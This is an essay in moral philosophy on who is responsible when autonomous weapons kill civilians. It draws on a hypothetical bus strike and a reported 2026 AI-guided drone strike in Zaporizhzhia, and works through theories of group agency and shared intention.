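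Suppose a weapon's designer can record a defect in either of two databases, and an army's lawyer has time to search only one. If nobody has told them which to use, the lawyer will miss the warning half of the time, and neither of them can improve the odds alone. A rule naming one database would solve the problem. If it was somebody's job to write that rule, that person may be to blame for a missed warning, but if it was nobody's job, there is still nobody to blame.

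Braham and van Hees also prove that, in a large class of procedures where nobody is a dictator (someone who can force any outcome they like), voids can be excluded only if responsibility is allowed to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie until the chair's vote decides for Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man.

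Responsibility for the bus might fragment in this way. The procurement official would be responsible for the fact that nobody could call the munition back, and the lawyer for its use in a region with many rebuilt buses. The families may find that unsatisfying, but in an army without a dictator, the alternative is to accept occasional responsibility voids. The theorem fits real armies only roughly, because Braham and van Hees assume that people know their options and their possible consequences, and the seven lacked important facts.

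### Five reviewers and one database

Suppose that five people review every proposed target, that any of them can reject it, and that each independently catches 60% of the wrong ones. A wrong target gets through only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. The best argument for distributed control is that a group of reviewers can be excellent even if none of them is especially good.

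Now suppose that 30% of the wrong targets come from errors in a shared source, such as an old map, which none of the reviewers can check. The reviewers miss all of these and about 1% of the rest, or about 31% of all wrong targets (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ = 0.307). Five more reviewers would only reduce this to 30%.

An army that tests its reviewers one at a time might not notice whether they tend to miss the same wrong targets or different ones. If each of five reviewers catches 60% of wrong targets, together they may miss 1% or 30%, depending on how much their misses overlap. People may also take less care when they know that others will check. If this lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 30%, the five will miss 17% of wrong targets, slightly more than two careful reviewers would. And if each of the five wrongly vetoes one legitimate target in ten, 41% of legitimate targets will fail the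 review, and commanders will want fewer reviewers.

In the bus case, the procurement official, the lawyer and the commander all relied on the same error rate, so their three approvals depended on a single set of trials. Shared software can have the same effect on a much larger scale. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes Israeli databases that track thousands of targets before a conflict, and the American use of Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and even automate targeting work. Ekelhof had already warned that software that selects the data people see may influence the choice of targets as much as software that fires a weapon, or more. If the software labels an object wrongly, five reviewers looking at the same screen may all miss the error.

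### Measuring the human share

Even a person with a final veto may contribute little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much. They use entropy, written H, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. Let Y be the machine's verdict on whether an object is a target, and let Z be whether an attack on it takes place. The human's share of causal responsibility is then

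Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is our uncertainty about whether there will be an attack. The numerator is the uncertainty left once we know the machine's verdict. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because no uncertainty is left, and 1 if the operator's decisions are independent of the verdict.

For example, suppose the machine classifies half of all vehicles as targets, and the operator overrules one verdict in ten, equally often in each direction. Before we know the verdict, an attack is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. Once we know it, there is still a 10% chance that the operator will disagree, which leaves about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. An operator who overrules only one verdict in a hundred has a share of about 8%.

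Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every attack, combining the machine's classification of an object with a separate observation of it. In their calculations, the human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and close to zero when it is three times as good. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, because the operator then has reason to trust the machine less. They conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, and that the operator may be blamed for outcomes that the machine mostly determined.

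These figures are for a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that conditions stay the same. More fundamentally, the formula measures how independent people are of the machine, not how well they control it. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%, while one who conscientiously checks every target, ready to stop a wrong attack, may have a share of zero because the machine was never wrong. The formula also counts the work of the labeller and the designer as the machine's. It can therefore be used to identify a veto that makes no difference, but not to determine whether seven people together had enough control.

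### Control gaps

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate should worry about control gaps rather than responsibility gaps. A control gap exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what would keep its risks morally acceptable. They deny that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. Some of the harm, in their view, is nobody's fault, so no blame is missing. In other cases, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

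A control gap can exist before anyone is hurt. If the region had enough rebuilt buses to make the munition too dangerous for that road, the gap existed from the moment of launch and would have existed even if no bus had come. An advantage of the idea is that an army can look for such gaps and close them without first deciding whom to blame.

The problem of many hands remains. Someone has to decide what risk is acceptable, and someone has to find out whether the weapon exceeds it. In the bus case these were different people. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that either nobody was to blame for the fourteen deaths or someone earlier in the process was. They may well be right, but the disagreement about the bus is over which of the two is true.

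### When partial controls add up

If the army wants to use the same munition again with the same division of work, it first needs better coordination, so that a warning reaches the person whose decision depends on it. The experts Jayanti and Avin interviewed thought commanders should hear about a weapon's limits, its record in similar situations and anything new about the present one. Here, that would have meant telling the commander that the region had rebuilt buses, and how many.

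The army also needs independent checks. A second team could test the munition on vehicles photographed in the region, without using the first team's list of vehicle types. Independence can conflict with coordination, because colleagues who talk pass on mistakes as well as warnings. To limit this, reviewers could write down their own judgments before they see anyone else's.

Somebody must be able to stop an attack after the relevant facts come in. The army had turned down a video link because the enemy would usually have jammed it, but the effect of jamming depends on what the munition does when it loses contact. If the munition attacks unless someone objects, jamming removes the veto. If it needs permission for each attack, the operator holds something like the second key, and jamming only makes the weapon useless. Douer and Meyer's model gives the human the same share in both designs because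 it leaves out time and lost connections. An army may not want a weapon that the enemy can disable by jamming, but it should admit that it is giving up late control for reliability.

Finally, someone has to know what each step assumes about the others and whether those assumptions still hold, though this person need not know everything the seven knew. The labelling guide was reliable only if a military frame meant a military vehicle. The lawyer's condition depended on commanders being able to predict civilian traffic, but they could not predict an evacuation from three days of surveillance. The person who checks these assumptions also needs the authority to halt the launch.

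If jamming rules out late control, more depends on what the army knows at launch. It could then cut the search from forty minutes to five and launch only right after a reconnaissance flight has found the road clear of buses.

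## Whether an armed force can be an agent that controls its weapons

In the bus case the army chose the permitted error rate, bought the munition and divided up the work, so it is natural to say that the army as a whole controlled the munition and should answer for the fourteen deaths. This claim makes sense only if an army can itself decide and act, and is not just a name for its soldiers and officials. Philosophers call an organization a group agent if it forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them through its members.

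### What makes an organization an agent

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French wrote an influential defense of the idea that a business corporation can be an agent. On his account, a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: a chart of roles, which sets out who reports to whom and who decides what, and a set of rules and policies, which determine which decisions count as the corporation's own. If the board follows its usual procedure and approves dumping waste in a river to cut costs, the corporation has acted for a corporate reason, whereas a manager who dumps the waste to settle a private quarrel has acted as an individual.

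Armies have unusually explicit structures of this kind. An officer who fires one of the army's missiles at a personal rival's house acts outside them, so the army has not attacked the house. By French's test, the army did attack the bus, because the operator launched on a commander's order, with a lawyer's approval, using a munition that met a written requirement.

One objection is that charts and policies often do not show how an organization really decides. Officers may have learned to avoid a slow legal office, for example. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit rely less on the official structure. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on both. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get it. In an army,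 intelligence files and certified test results serve as beliefs, orders and objectives serve as desires, and units act on them.

List argues that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one, so calling a group an agent may be more than a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational states. Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a single agent does not help to explain what they do. Even workers on strike are not a group agent merely because they act together, in List's view. An army seems to be one, since it can pursue the same objective for years while most of its officers move to other posts.

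### A targeting cell of three

The best argument that a group can have judgments of its own comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose the three members of a targeting cell disagree about a strike, which the cell may approve only if the target is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

| Member | This is a military objective | Civilian harm is not excessive | The strike may go ahead |
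|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both requirements and rejects the strike that meets them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual views, count the members equally, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always reach a complete and consistent result. To be consistent, a group therefore has to let its answer to some question differ from what its members think about that question.

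If the cell votes on the two requirements and accepts whatever follows, it approves a strike that two of its three members reject. With a third requirement, that the attackers have taken all feasible precautions, the cell can approve a strike that all three members reject. This happens if A doubts only the first requirement, B only the second and C only the third, because each requirement then passes by two votes to one. To discover the cell's judgment, one would therefore have to know its procedure as well as the members' views on the strike.

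The dilemma does not show that the cell understands what it has judged, since a spreadsheet could combine the votes in the same way. It also does not show that the cell should use this procedure. If one member's doubt about any requirement were enough to stop a strike, B or C could have stopped the first strike, and any of the three could have stopped the second. The cell would then reject more lawful targets, but it would never approve a strike that all its members opposed.

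### Command instead of votes

Commanders do not usually decide by vote, but dividing the work among specialists can produce the same result. Suppose a commander asks the analyst who identifies targets only whether the target is a military objective, and asks the specialist who estimates civilian harm only whether the harm would be excessive. The analyst says it is a military objective, the specialist says the harm would not be excessive, and the commander orders the strike. Neither adviser thinks the strike should go ahead, and the commander supports it only because of their answers.

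A more serious worry is that an army may just be an instrument of its commander. That is probably true of some militias. If everything a militia does depends on what its leader wants at the time, we gain nothing by counting the militia as a second agent. But the commander in the bus case inherited the munition, the error rate and the lawyer's condition, and a replacement would have inherited them too. A rough test is how much of a force's conduct would change if its commander were replaced.

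### Pettit's three conditions

Some agents are not proper targets for blame. A dog acts on beliefs and desires, but we do not think it guilty of anything. Pettit's 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated* sets three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must be able to judge the options, which takes understanding and access to evidence. And it must have the control needed to choose based on that judgment.

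The army easily meets the first condition, because it chose between a munition that nobody could call back and a more expensive one with a video link. On the second, List points out that well-organized corporations have compliance departments and ethics committees, so outsiders can challenge a corporation's actions and get reasons in reply. An army's lawyers and investigators can do the same job. Evidence is a harder matter in the bus case, because different people held different parts of it.

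The third condition seems impossible to meet, because if the operator controls the launch, there seems to be nothing left for the army to control. Pettit answers with an example from physics. Water boils in a closed flask until one molecule strikes a weak point in the glass and breaks it. That molecule broke the flask, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would.

Pettit's flask example fits the army's use of the munition well. Over three hundred launches, some munitions were almost certain to find wrong targets, whoever the operator was. Both the operator and the army could have control, because the operator controlled whether this munition was launched and the army controlled whether there would be launches of this kind at all. But neither controlled which vehicle the munition would find, and Pettit's argument does not show otherwise.

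A group can meet the three conditions without being guilty. Pettit discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company sloppy "from top to bottom", but, as List recounts, nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The ferry company is a fairly easy case because its procedures were terrible. The army in the bus case had careful procedures with a gap in them, and we still have to ask whether it should have noticed the gap.

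### Whether a force responds to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, which the tracking and tracing conditions adapted, requires responsiveness to reasons. They divide this into two parts:

- *Receptivity* is the ability to recognize reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. An army that stopped using a weapon after two civilian deaths but saw no problem with twenty would not have it.
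- *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza ask for less here. It is enough that the process would lead to a different action in response to some good reason, because they think that a process which can react to one such reason can react to others.

In an armed force, the relevant process runs from the first report of a problem to a change in what units do. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, calls a similar process institutional learning. An organization can review its actions and their results, compare them with its own values or others' expectations, and revise its rules and culture. Erskine argues that such learning is more than the sum of what the members learn. An army may teach a lesson to recruits who joined after the mistake happened, and it may also forget something that every officer in one unit knows.

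Whether a particular force can do this is an empirical matter, and outsiders can look for signs of it.

| Process | A sign that it responds to reasons | How a force could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The force changes its rules for a weapon after units report that the rules do not fit local conditions | Each edition repeats the last, and units pass on workarounds by word of mouth |
| Legal review | Lawyers sometimes refuse or restrict a weapon, and look again after a software update or a move to another region | Every weapon passes, and an approval for the desert follows the weapon into a city |
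| Reporting | A villager's report of a wrong target reaches somebody who can stop the weapon | The unit investigates itself and counts only the errors that its own sensors recorded |
| Suspension | The force stops using the weapon after a set number of errors, and has done so at least once | The rule exists, but nobody may use it during an offensive |

An inspector could test an armed force's response before a disaster happens. During an exercise, the inspector could send in a realistic report that a munition had hit a rebuilt bus, then see who learns of it, how long the report takes to reach them and whether anyone cancels the next launch.

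These processes depend on each other. Suppose the army suspends the munition if four or more of its first fifty attacks hit wrong targets. If the true error rate is two in a hundred, which the army permits, the chance of a needless suspension is only about 2%. If the true rate in some region is ten in a hundred, the chance that the army suspends the munition there is 75%. But if poor reporting means the army learns of only half the errors, that chance falls to 24% under the same rule.

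The army had made its own reporting worse by rejecting the video link. Without it, the army would learn that a weapon had hit the wrong target only if someone reached the wreck or listened to people living nearby. Even if jamming had cut the link in four attacks out of five, the army would have seen some of its mistakes.

Fischer and Ravizza also require the process that produces an action to be the agent's own. If only the manufacturer can read the munition's records or retrain its software, an army can notice an error and stop using the weapon, but it cannot correct the fault or check that anyone else has.

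A force that fails these tests may have been unable to respond, or it may have been able to and not done so, and the two cases call for opposite verdicts about blame. Suppose an army ignores thirty reports that a munition has killed civilians, then suspends its use within an hour after it hits a general's car. By Fischer and Ravizza's reasoning, the suspension shows that the army could have acted on the earlier reports, so it is to blame for ignoring them. An army with no means of collecting reports seems less capable and so less blameworthy, but blaming it less for that reason would reward forces for staying ignorant.

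List's partial answer is that societies should permit powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. A legislature could apply this to an army by refusing to pay for an autonomous weapon until the army shows that error reports lead to changes. If the legislature pays anyway, it is partly at fault. The people who set up the army without a reporting system, knowing that it would need one, would also be to blame as individuals.

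Even a responsive army controls a weapon only over time, by learning from earlier attacks and changing later ones. If the bus was the munition's first wrong target in the field, there were no earlier errors to report, and the army's best reason to act differently was the designer's warning about modified vehicles. Once the munition was in the air, the army had no more control over it than the operator did.

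### Units, ministries and states

"The army" may also be the wrong group. The operator belonged to a unit, the unit to an army, the army to a defense ministry and the ministry to a state, and several of these may be group agents at once. Under the criteria Erskine proposes, what she calls an institutional moral agent has an identity beyond that of its members and keeps it over time. It can commit itself to a course that some or all members would not have chosen, and can reflect on its reasons for doing so. It also has the means to carry out its decisions and sees itself as a single body.

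Erskine holds that most states meet these criteria. Individuals answer for their own contributions to a war, but waging one is "necessarily a corporate act". Erskine counts organizations of states as agents only at times, because their members' sovereignty can interfere with common action. For example, if each government in a coalition could amend the munition's target list, the coalition might be able to suspend its use one month and be unable to agree the next.

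Because an armed force contains smaller organizations, the problem of many hands recurs among organizations as well as people. The unit chose the road, a procurement office bought the munition, army headquarters set the error limit and the ministry approved the test budget. Each might argue that it met its own standard. A reasonable approach is to look for the lowest level that could have changed both how the munition was tested and where it flew. No battalion has that power, so the fault in the bus case, if there was one, lies with headquarters or the ministry. Blaming the state as a whole would be easier, but the families would learn very little about which decision was wrong.

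### Contractors and the military-industrial complex

Suppose again that the designer works for a software company, which is outside the army but is probably a group agent itself. List holds that individuals share responsibility for what a group agent does if they helped to carry out the act, authorized it or designed the organization. Designing an organization's weapon is close to designing the organization, because recognition software now makes part of a decision that soldiers used to make.

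In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor (2021) accepts that individuals are responsible for what autonomous weapons do in some cases, but not in all. For the remaining cases, Taylor assigns responsibilities to the group agents within the military-industrial complex (the armed forces, arms makers and government offices that together produce and use weapons) and to the complex as a whole. This may close the responsibility gap "or at least reduce its costs". If so, one moral objection to autonomous weapons is weaker, and using them would be permissible in more cases. Taylor's later work was less hopeful about what collective responsibility could achieve here.

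The proposal is easier to accept for an arms maker than for the military-industrial complex. An arms maker has a board, a budget and a legal department, and it can recall a product. The members of the complex compete for contracts and sometimes sue each other, and nobody can decide on behalf of them all to withdraw a munition. The complex looks more like List's strikers than like a firm, since its members bring about a result without forming another agent. Perhaps they still ought to organize themselves so that warnings pass between them, but that duty belongs to each army and company, and it does not by itself give the complex control over anything.

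### Individualist objections

Manuel Velasquez defended the opposing view in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, arguing that we are responsible for an act only if we bring it about by moving our own bodies on our own intentions. A corporation has no body and acts only through people with wills of their own. On this view, an armed force does not control its operator as the operator controls the hand that launches a munition, because the operator can refuse.

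Defenders of group agency agree that a group can act only if some of its members act, but they deny that this makes the group's action the members' action. List distinguishes what members do as responsible agents from what they contribute as parts of the structure, sometimes without knowing it. The labeller contributed to the attack on the bus but did not attack anyone. Pettit's flask example also supports their view, because an army that can replace one reluctant operator does not depend on that operator's will. But it would depend on the operators' wills if they all refused, and individualists can fairly point to mutinies.

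In a later article, *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) attributes a mistake in the main argument for corporate agents to the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. For example, a thousand soldiers can surround a town although no single soldier can, but it does not follow that something other than the soldiers is surrounding it. Similarly, if no single member of a group is responsible for a disaster, it does not follow that something other than the members is. The members may be responsible together, as supporters of joint responsibility such as Miller hold.

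This is a good objection to inferring a group agent merely from a shortage of blame. List rejects that inference too. A hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does just because few people are to blame for it. The targeting cell gives a different reason to think a group can be an agent. The soldiers around the town all intend to surround it, whereas the cell can approve a strike that none of its members supports. To explain why the aircraft took off, we have to mention the cell's judgment as well as its members' judgments. An individualist could still answer that three people and a voting rule are enough to explain the approval, and that calling the combination an agent adds nothing. That seems right for one vote, but the case for an agent is stronger when an organization makes thousands of connected judgments, keeps them consistent and corrects them.

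Velasquez also thinks that we speak of organizations' intentions only in an "as-if" sense, as when we say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. People do see minds where there are none. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane. Our readiness to speak of an angry army or a proud regiment is therefore poor evidence that these groups have minds.

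List accepts that being easy to interpret as an agent is only evidence of agency, and that an agent must actually have states that represent the world and guide its actions. But a thermostat has something like this too, so the case for an army's agency has to rest on the more demanding ability to judge reasons. People can explain to an army why a labelling guide is dangerous, and the army can answer, dispute the point or rewrite the guide. A human being always gives the answer, but List thinks this does not matter so long as the organization's conduct responds to the argument, whatever the mechanism.

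Anyone who uses that answer against Sparrow must give up the requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer. Sparrow ruled out blaming machines because they cannot suffer. Armies cannot suffer either, although their members can, and Erskine says plainly that institutions are not sentient. Anyone who holds an army responsible must therefore find another reason for not blaming the munition.

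### Machines inside the group

One such reason, given by Courtenage (2023) in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, is that designers fix in advance the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices, so it resembles a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated. People design organizations too, but an organization's choices still pass through members who can choose freely. Courtenage allows that a loose enough design might one day leave a machine enough freedom. Erskine similarly argues that a machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise its own programming and act on its own reasons, which no present machine can do. The US Navy describes the Phalanx, a ship's defense system, as autonomously searching for, evaluating and engaging targets, but Erskine calls this autonomy "in a very weak sense".

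List is more open to the idea that machines could be responsible, and suggests that group agents are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people and procedures instead of electronics. If that is right, an army does not stop being an agent when it gives some of its work to software. The software may be part of the agent, as a filing system or a staff office is, even if it could never bear blame alone.

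It is hard to say how much of its work an army can hand over to software before it can no longer be blamed. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a group of humans can understand moral matters because its members can. A group that mixes humans and AI agents keeps that understanding as long as some of its members are human. But it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which parts they must play.

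One might try to avoid the difficulty by treating the humans in the group as a smaller group agent and blaming only them. Storrs-Fox replies that a company's left-handed employees have no goals or decisions of their own as left-handers, and would not acquire any if AI replaced all their right-handed colleagues. Similarly, the human staff of an automated headquarters may coordinate only through the software. The group of humans and AI may then be the only group agent to blame. Storrs-Fox sees an advantage in this, since what an AI agent does as a member of a group is also the group's action, and the group may be able to answer for it. It would follow that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of such groups.

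In the bus case, people used moral judgment in buying the munition, restricting it and sending it over the road, but nobody used it in selecting that particular vehicle. If the action in question is the search of the road, the army could be culpable for it, with the deaths as its result, but Storrs-Fox's condition looks hard to meet if the action is the choice of the bus. Describing the action as the search seems fairer, because it fits what the army was in a position to decide.

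A more automated army might not be culpable under either description. Suppose software writes the munition's requirement, plans the trials, drafts the legal approval and proposes the road, and officers sign each document within seconds. The army could still have accurate files, clear objectives and the ability to act on them, and so count as an agent by List and Pettit's basic conditions. But it would have lost most of its ability to judge its actions morally. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take full responsibility for them. An army could offer to be that representative, but on Storrs-Fox's view the offer would mean little unless its officers had the time, knowledge and authority to reject what the software proposed.

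## Shared intention and who intends a killing by an autonomous weapon

People can act together without forming an organization. Two neighbours can carry a sofa that neither could move alone, without becoming a group agent. Philosophers explain this by a shared intention, which is the state of mind, or the linked states of mind, by which several people intend to do something together. If the people behind an autonomous weapon share an intention to attack, each of them could be responsible for the attack because they intended it with the others. It may then be unnecessary to find one person who controlled everything, or to treat the army as an agent. But when a weapon selects its own targets, it is often unclear who intended which deaths.

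### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded by a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. That evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) gave the emergency service's count of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

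Most of what the public knows about the weapon comes from a New York Times investigation published seven weeks later. The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap plywood aircraft that normally needs an operator and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version that navigates, searches for a target and makes the final dive by itself, using only a camera and an onboard computer.

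Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had no antennas, and the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside such drones, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said that the data on the module was unencrypted. It included pictures of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course, and code for the kinds of object it was to attack. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* reports that these included propane tanks.

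Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, but The Insider and Meduza report that they sent it to the station and let the software choose the final target. If that report is right, whoever trained the software had already chosen tanks as the target, perhaps months earlier and for use at any gas station. On either account, people had determined that tanks were a legitimate target, although analysts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) feared that machines now determine what counts as one.

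According to The Insider, the software selected a target on the final stretch of the flight, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the target. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a steering failure, not a wrong choice of target. Such a crash is much like an artillery shell falling short, and Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that do.

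Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukrainian assessments tentatively identify two Russian units as the main users of the AI version but do not establish who launched this drone. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, although Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporting also does not establish whether the operators wanted to destroy fuel or to kill the people buying it.

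Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, and observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The answer depends on which of the many people behind such a weapon intend the attack, and on whether intending to hit a target category can amount to intending a death.

### What it takes to intend something together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual plans. On his account, you and I share an intention to paint a house if three conditions hold:

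1. Each of us intends that we paint the house.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because of both our intentions, and by way of plans that mesh, meaning that we can carry them all out. Our plans do not mesh if I want the house red all over and you want it blue.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

Under the second condition, you do not share an intention with a gangster who intends that the two of you go to New York together and locks you in the trunk of the car. The commander and the operator in the bus case meet all three conditions for the search of the road. The lawyer, who had approved a type of use in advance, had no plans for that road.

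Margaret Gilbert thinks that individual intentions like these are neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared intention. On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do something. They become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and everyone knows it. Nobody can then cancel the commitment alone, and anyone who drops out owes the others an explanation. Two walkers who have agreed to climb a hill still share that intention even if both have privately decided to turn back. The account suits armies rather well, because soldiers who have accepted that a commander decides for the unit may be committed to an attack they have not heard of yet.

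John Searle locates shared intention in each person's mind. He calls it a we-intention, with roughly the form "we are doing this, and I am doing my part of it", and denies that it can be reduced to "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. If it starts to rain in a park and everyone runs to the same shelter, each person intends only to keep dry. If a dance company made the same movements in an outdoor performance, its members would have we-intentions. Since a we-intention is a state of one mind, someone could have it while being wrong about what the others intend, or even about whether they exist.

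Christopher Kutz sets weaker conditions for shared intention than Bratman does. He requires only what he calls participatory intentions, which are intentions to do one's part in a collective act as a contribution to a goal of the group. People act together if the goals of these intentions overlap enough. They need no detailed beliefs about each other's plans, and no influence over each other. Kutz developed the idea to explain complicity. He holds that someone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for it, however little difference their participation makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many crews took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had been absent.

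Scott Shapiro is concerned with large groups in which many members do not care about the goal. Two painters who dislike each other, and who follow a homeowner's instructions only for the money, can paint a house together without caring whether it gets painted. Shapiro therefore starts from a shared plan. Someone must have designed the plan with the members in mind, so that they could do something together. The members must accept it, by committing to do their own parts and let others do theirs, and must then intentionally carry out their parts. They must also be able to find out the parts of the plan that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with. Someone in authority can make the members' individual plans fit together, so the members do not have to. An army of conscripts can meet these conditions even if the conscripts do not care about its goal.

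### The designer and the data labeller

None of the seven people in the bus case intended to kill bus passengers, so under every account they had no shared intention to do that. But the accounts differ on who shared the intention to destroy a military truck on that road.

| Account | Commander and operator | Tester, lawyer and procurement official | Designer | Data labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
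| Bratman | Yes | No, since they had no plans for that road | No, for the same reason | No |
| Gilbert | Yes | Yes, if their posts committed them to the commander's decisions | Only if the contract did so too | No |
| Searle | Yes | If they think of the attacks as something "we" do | If the designer thinks so too | No |
| Kutz | Yes | Yes, since they did their parts so that the army could attack trucks | Yes | No |
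| Shapiro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The designer set how close a match had to be so that the munition would meet the army's requirement. On Kutz's account, it does not matter that the designer had never heard of the road, because the designer was knowingly contributing to the army's attacks on trucks. Bratman could at most find a shared intention to produce a munition that hits trucks. On Searle's account, if two designers wrote the same software with the same knowledge, but one thought of the war as "ours" and the other thought of the work as a job, only the first would share the intention. This difference in attitude seems a poor reason to blame one designer more than the other.

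The labeller is a harder case for Shapiro. Somebody designed the labelling task as part of a plan for a munition, and the labeller accepted the task and carried it out. The labeller could also read the guide and ask whoever did the spot checks. On a natural reading, this may satisfy Shapiro's conditions, even though the labeller did not know about the weapon. Similarly, during the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge in Tennessee operated machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines were for. In a clear sense they built the bomb together with the physicists, yet hardly anyone would blame them for Hiroshima. A shared plan can explain how an organization gets something done, but we need to know more before we blame the people who carried it out. If the labeller's employer had mentioned that the photographs were for a weapon, Kutz's answer would change to yes, while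 Bratman's would still be no.

Nvidia's engineers are less closely connected to the strike in Zaporizhzhia than the labeller is to the bus. The company told Gizmodo that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, and that it cannot track them after sale. Its engineers helped to cause the deaths, but nobody designed the Russian plan with them in mind, and they had not agreed to take part in it. However, whoever trained the software to attack propane tanks would meet Kutz's condition even without knowing about this gas station.

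### Intending the death of whoever fits a description

Someone who leaves a bomb on a train intends to kill whoever is sitting there, and nobody regards the killing as less intentional because the bomber may not know any of the passengers. W. V. Quine illustrated the distinction with a person who wants a sloop, who may want a particular boat or may be happy with any sloop. Intentions can be general in the same way. The fact that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category therefore doesn't prove that they intended no deaths.

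In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats choosing a particular person and choosing a category of people as target selection before a mission. American officials selected Osama bin Laden as a target before they sent anyone to capture or kill him. An army that programs a weapon to attack all enemy combatants in a given area has also selected its targets in advance, though it has no list of names.

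A general intention covers a victim only if the victim fits the intended description, and an autonomous weapon involves two descriptions, the commander's and the munition's. The commander over the supply road intended to destroy a military truck. The munition searched for a pattern it had learned from photographs sorted by vehicle frame. The bus fitted the pattern but was not a military truck.

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus meant to kill the stranger he met on the road, but did not mean to kill his father. This helps answer the objection that the operator attacked the bus on purpose, because the munition attacks whatever it classifies as a truck and the operator intended it to do so. The operator may have intentionally attacked the vehicle that the munition would select without intentionally attacking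 a bus full of civilians. How bad the act was depends on what the operator knew of those two descriptions.

An army cannot use this defense indefinitely. Suppose it wants to kill enemy fighters and programs a weapon to attack men carrying rifles, in a region where shepherds carry them too. If commanders learn that half of the dead were shepherds and leave the program as it is, it becomes hard to believe that they intend to kill only fighters, because they have chosen to keep attacking men with rifles knowing that many are shepherds.

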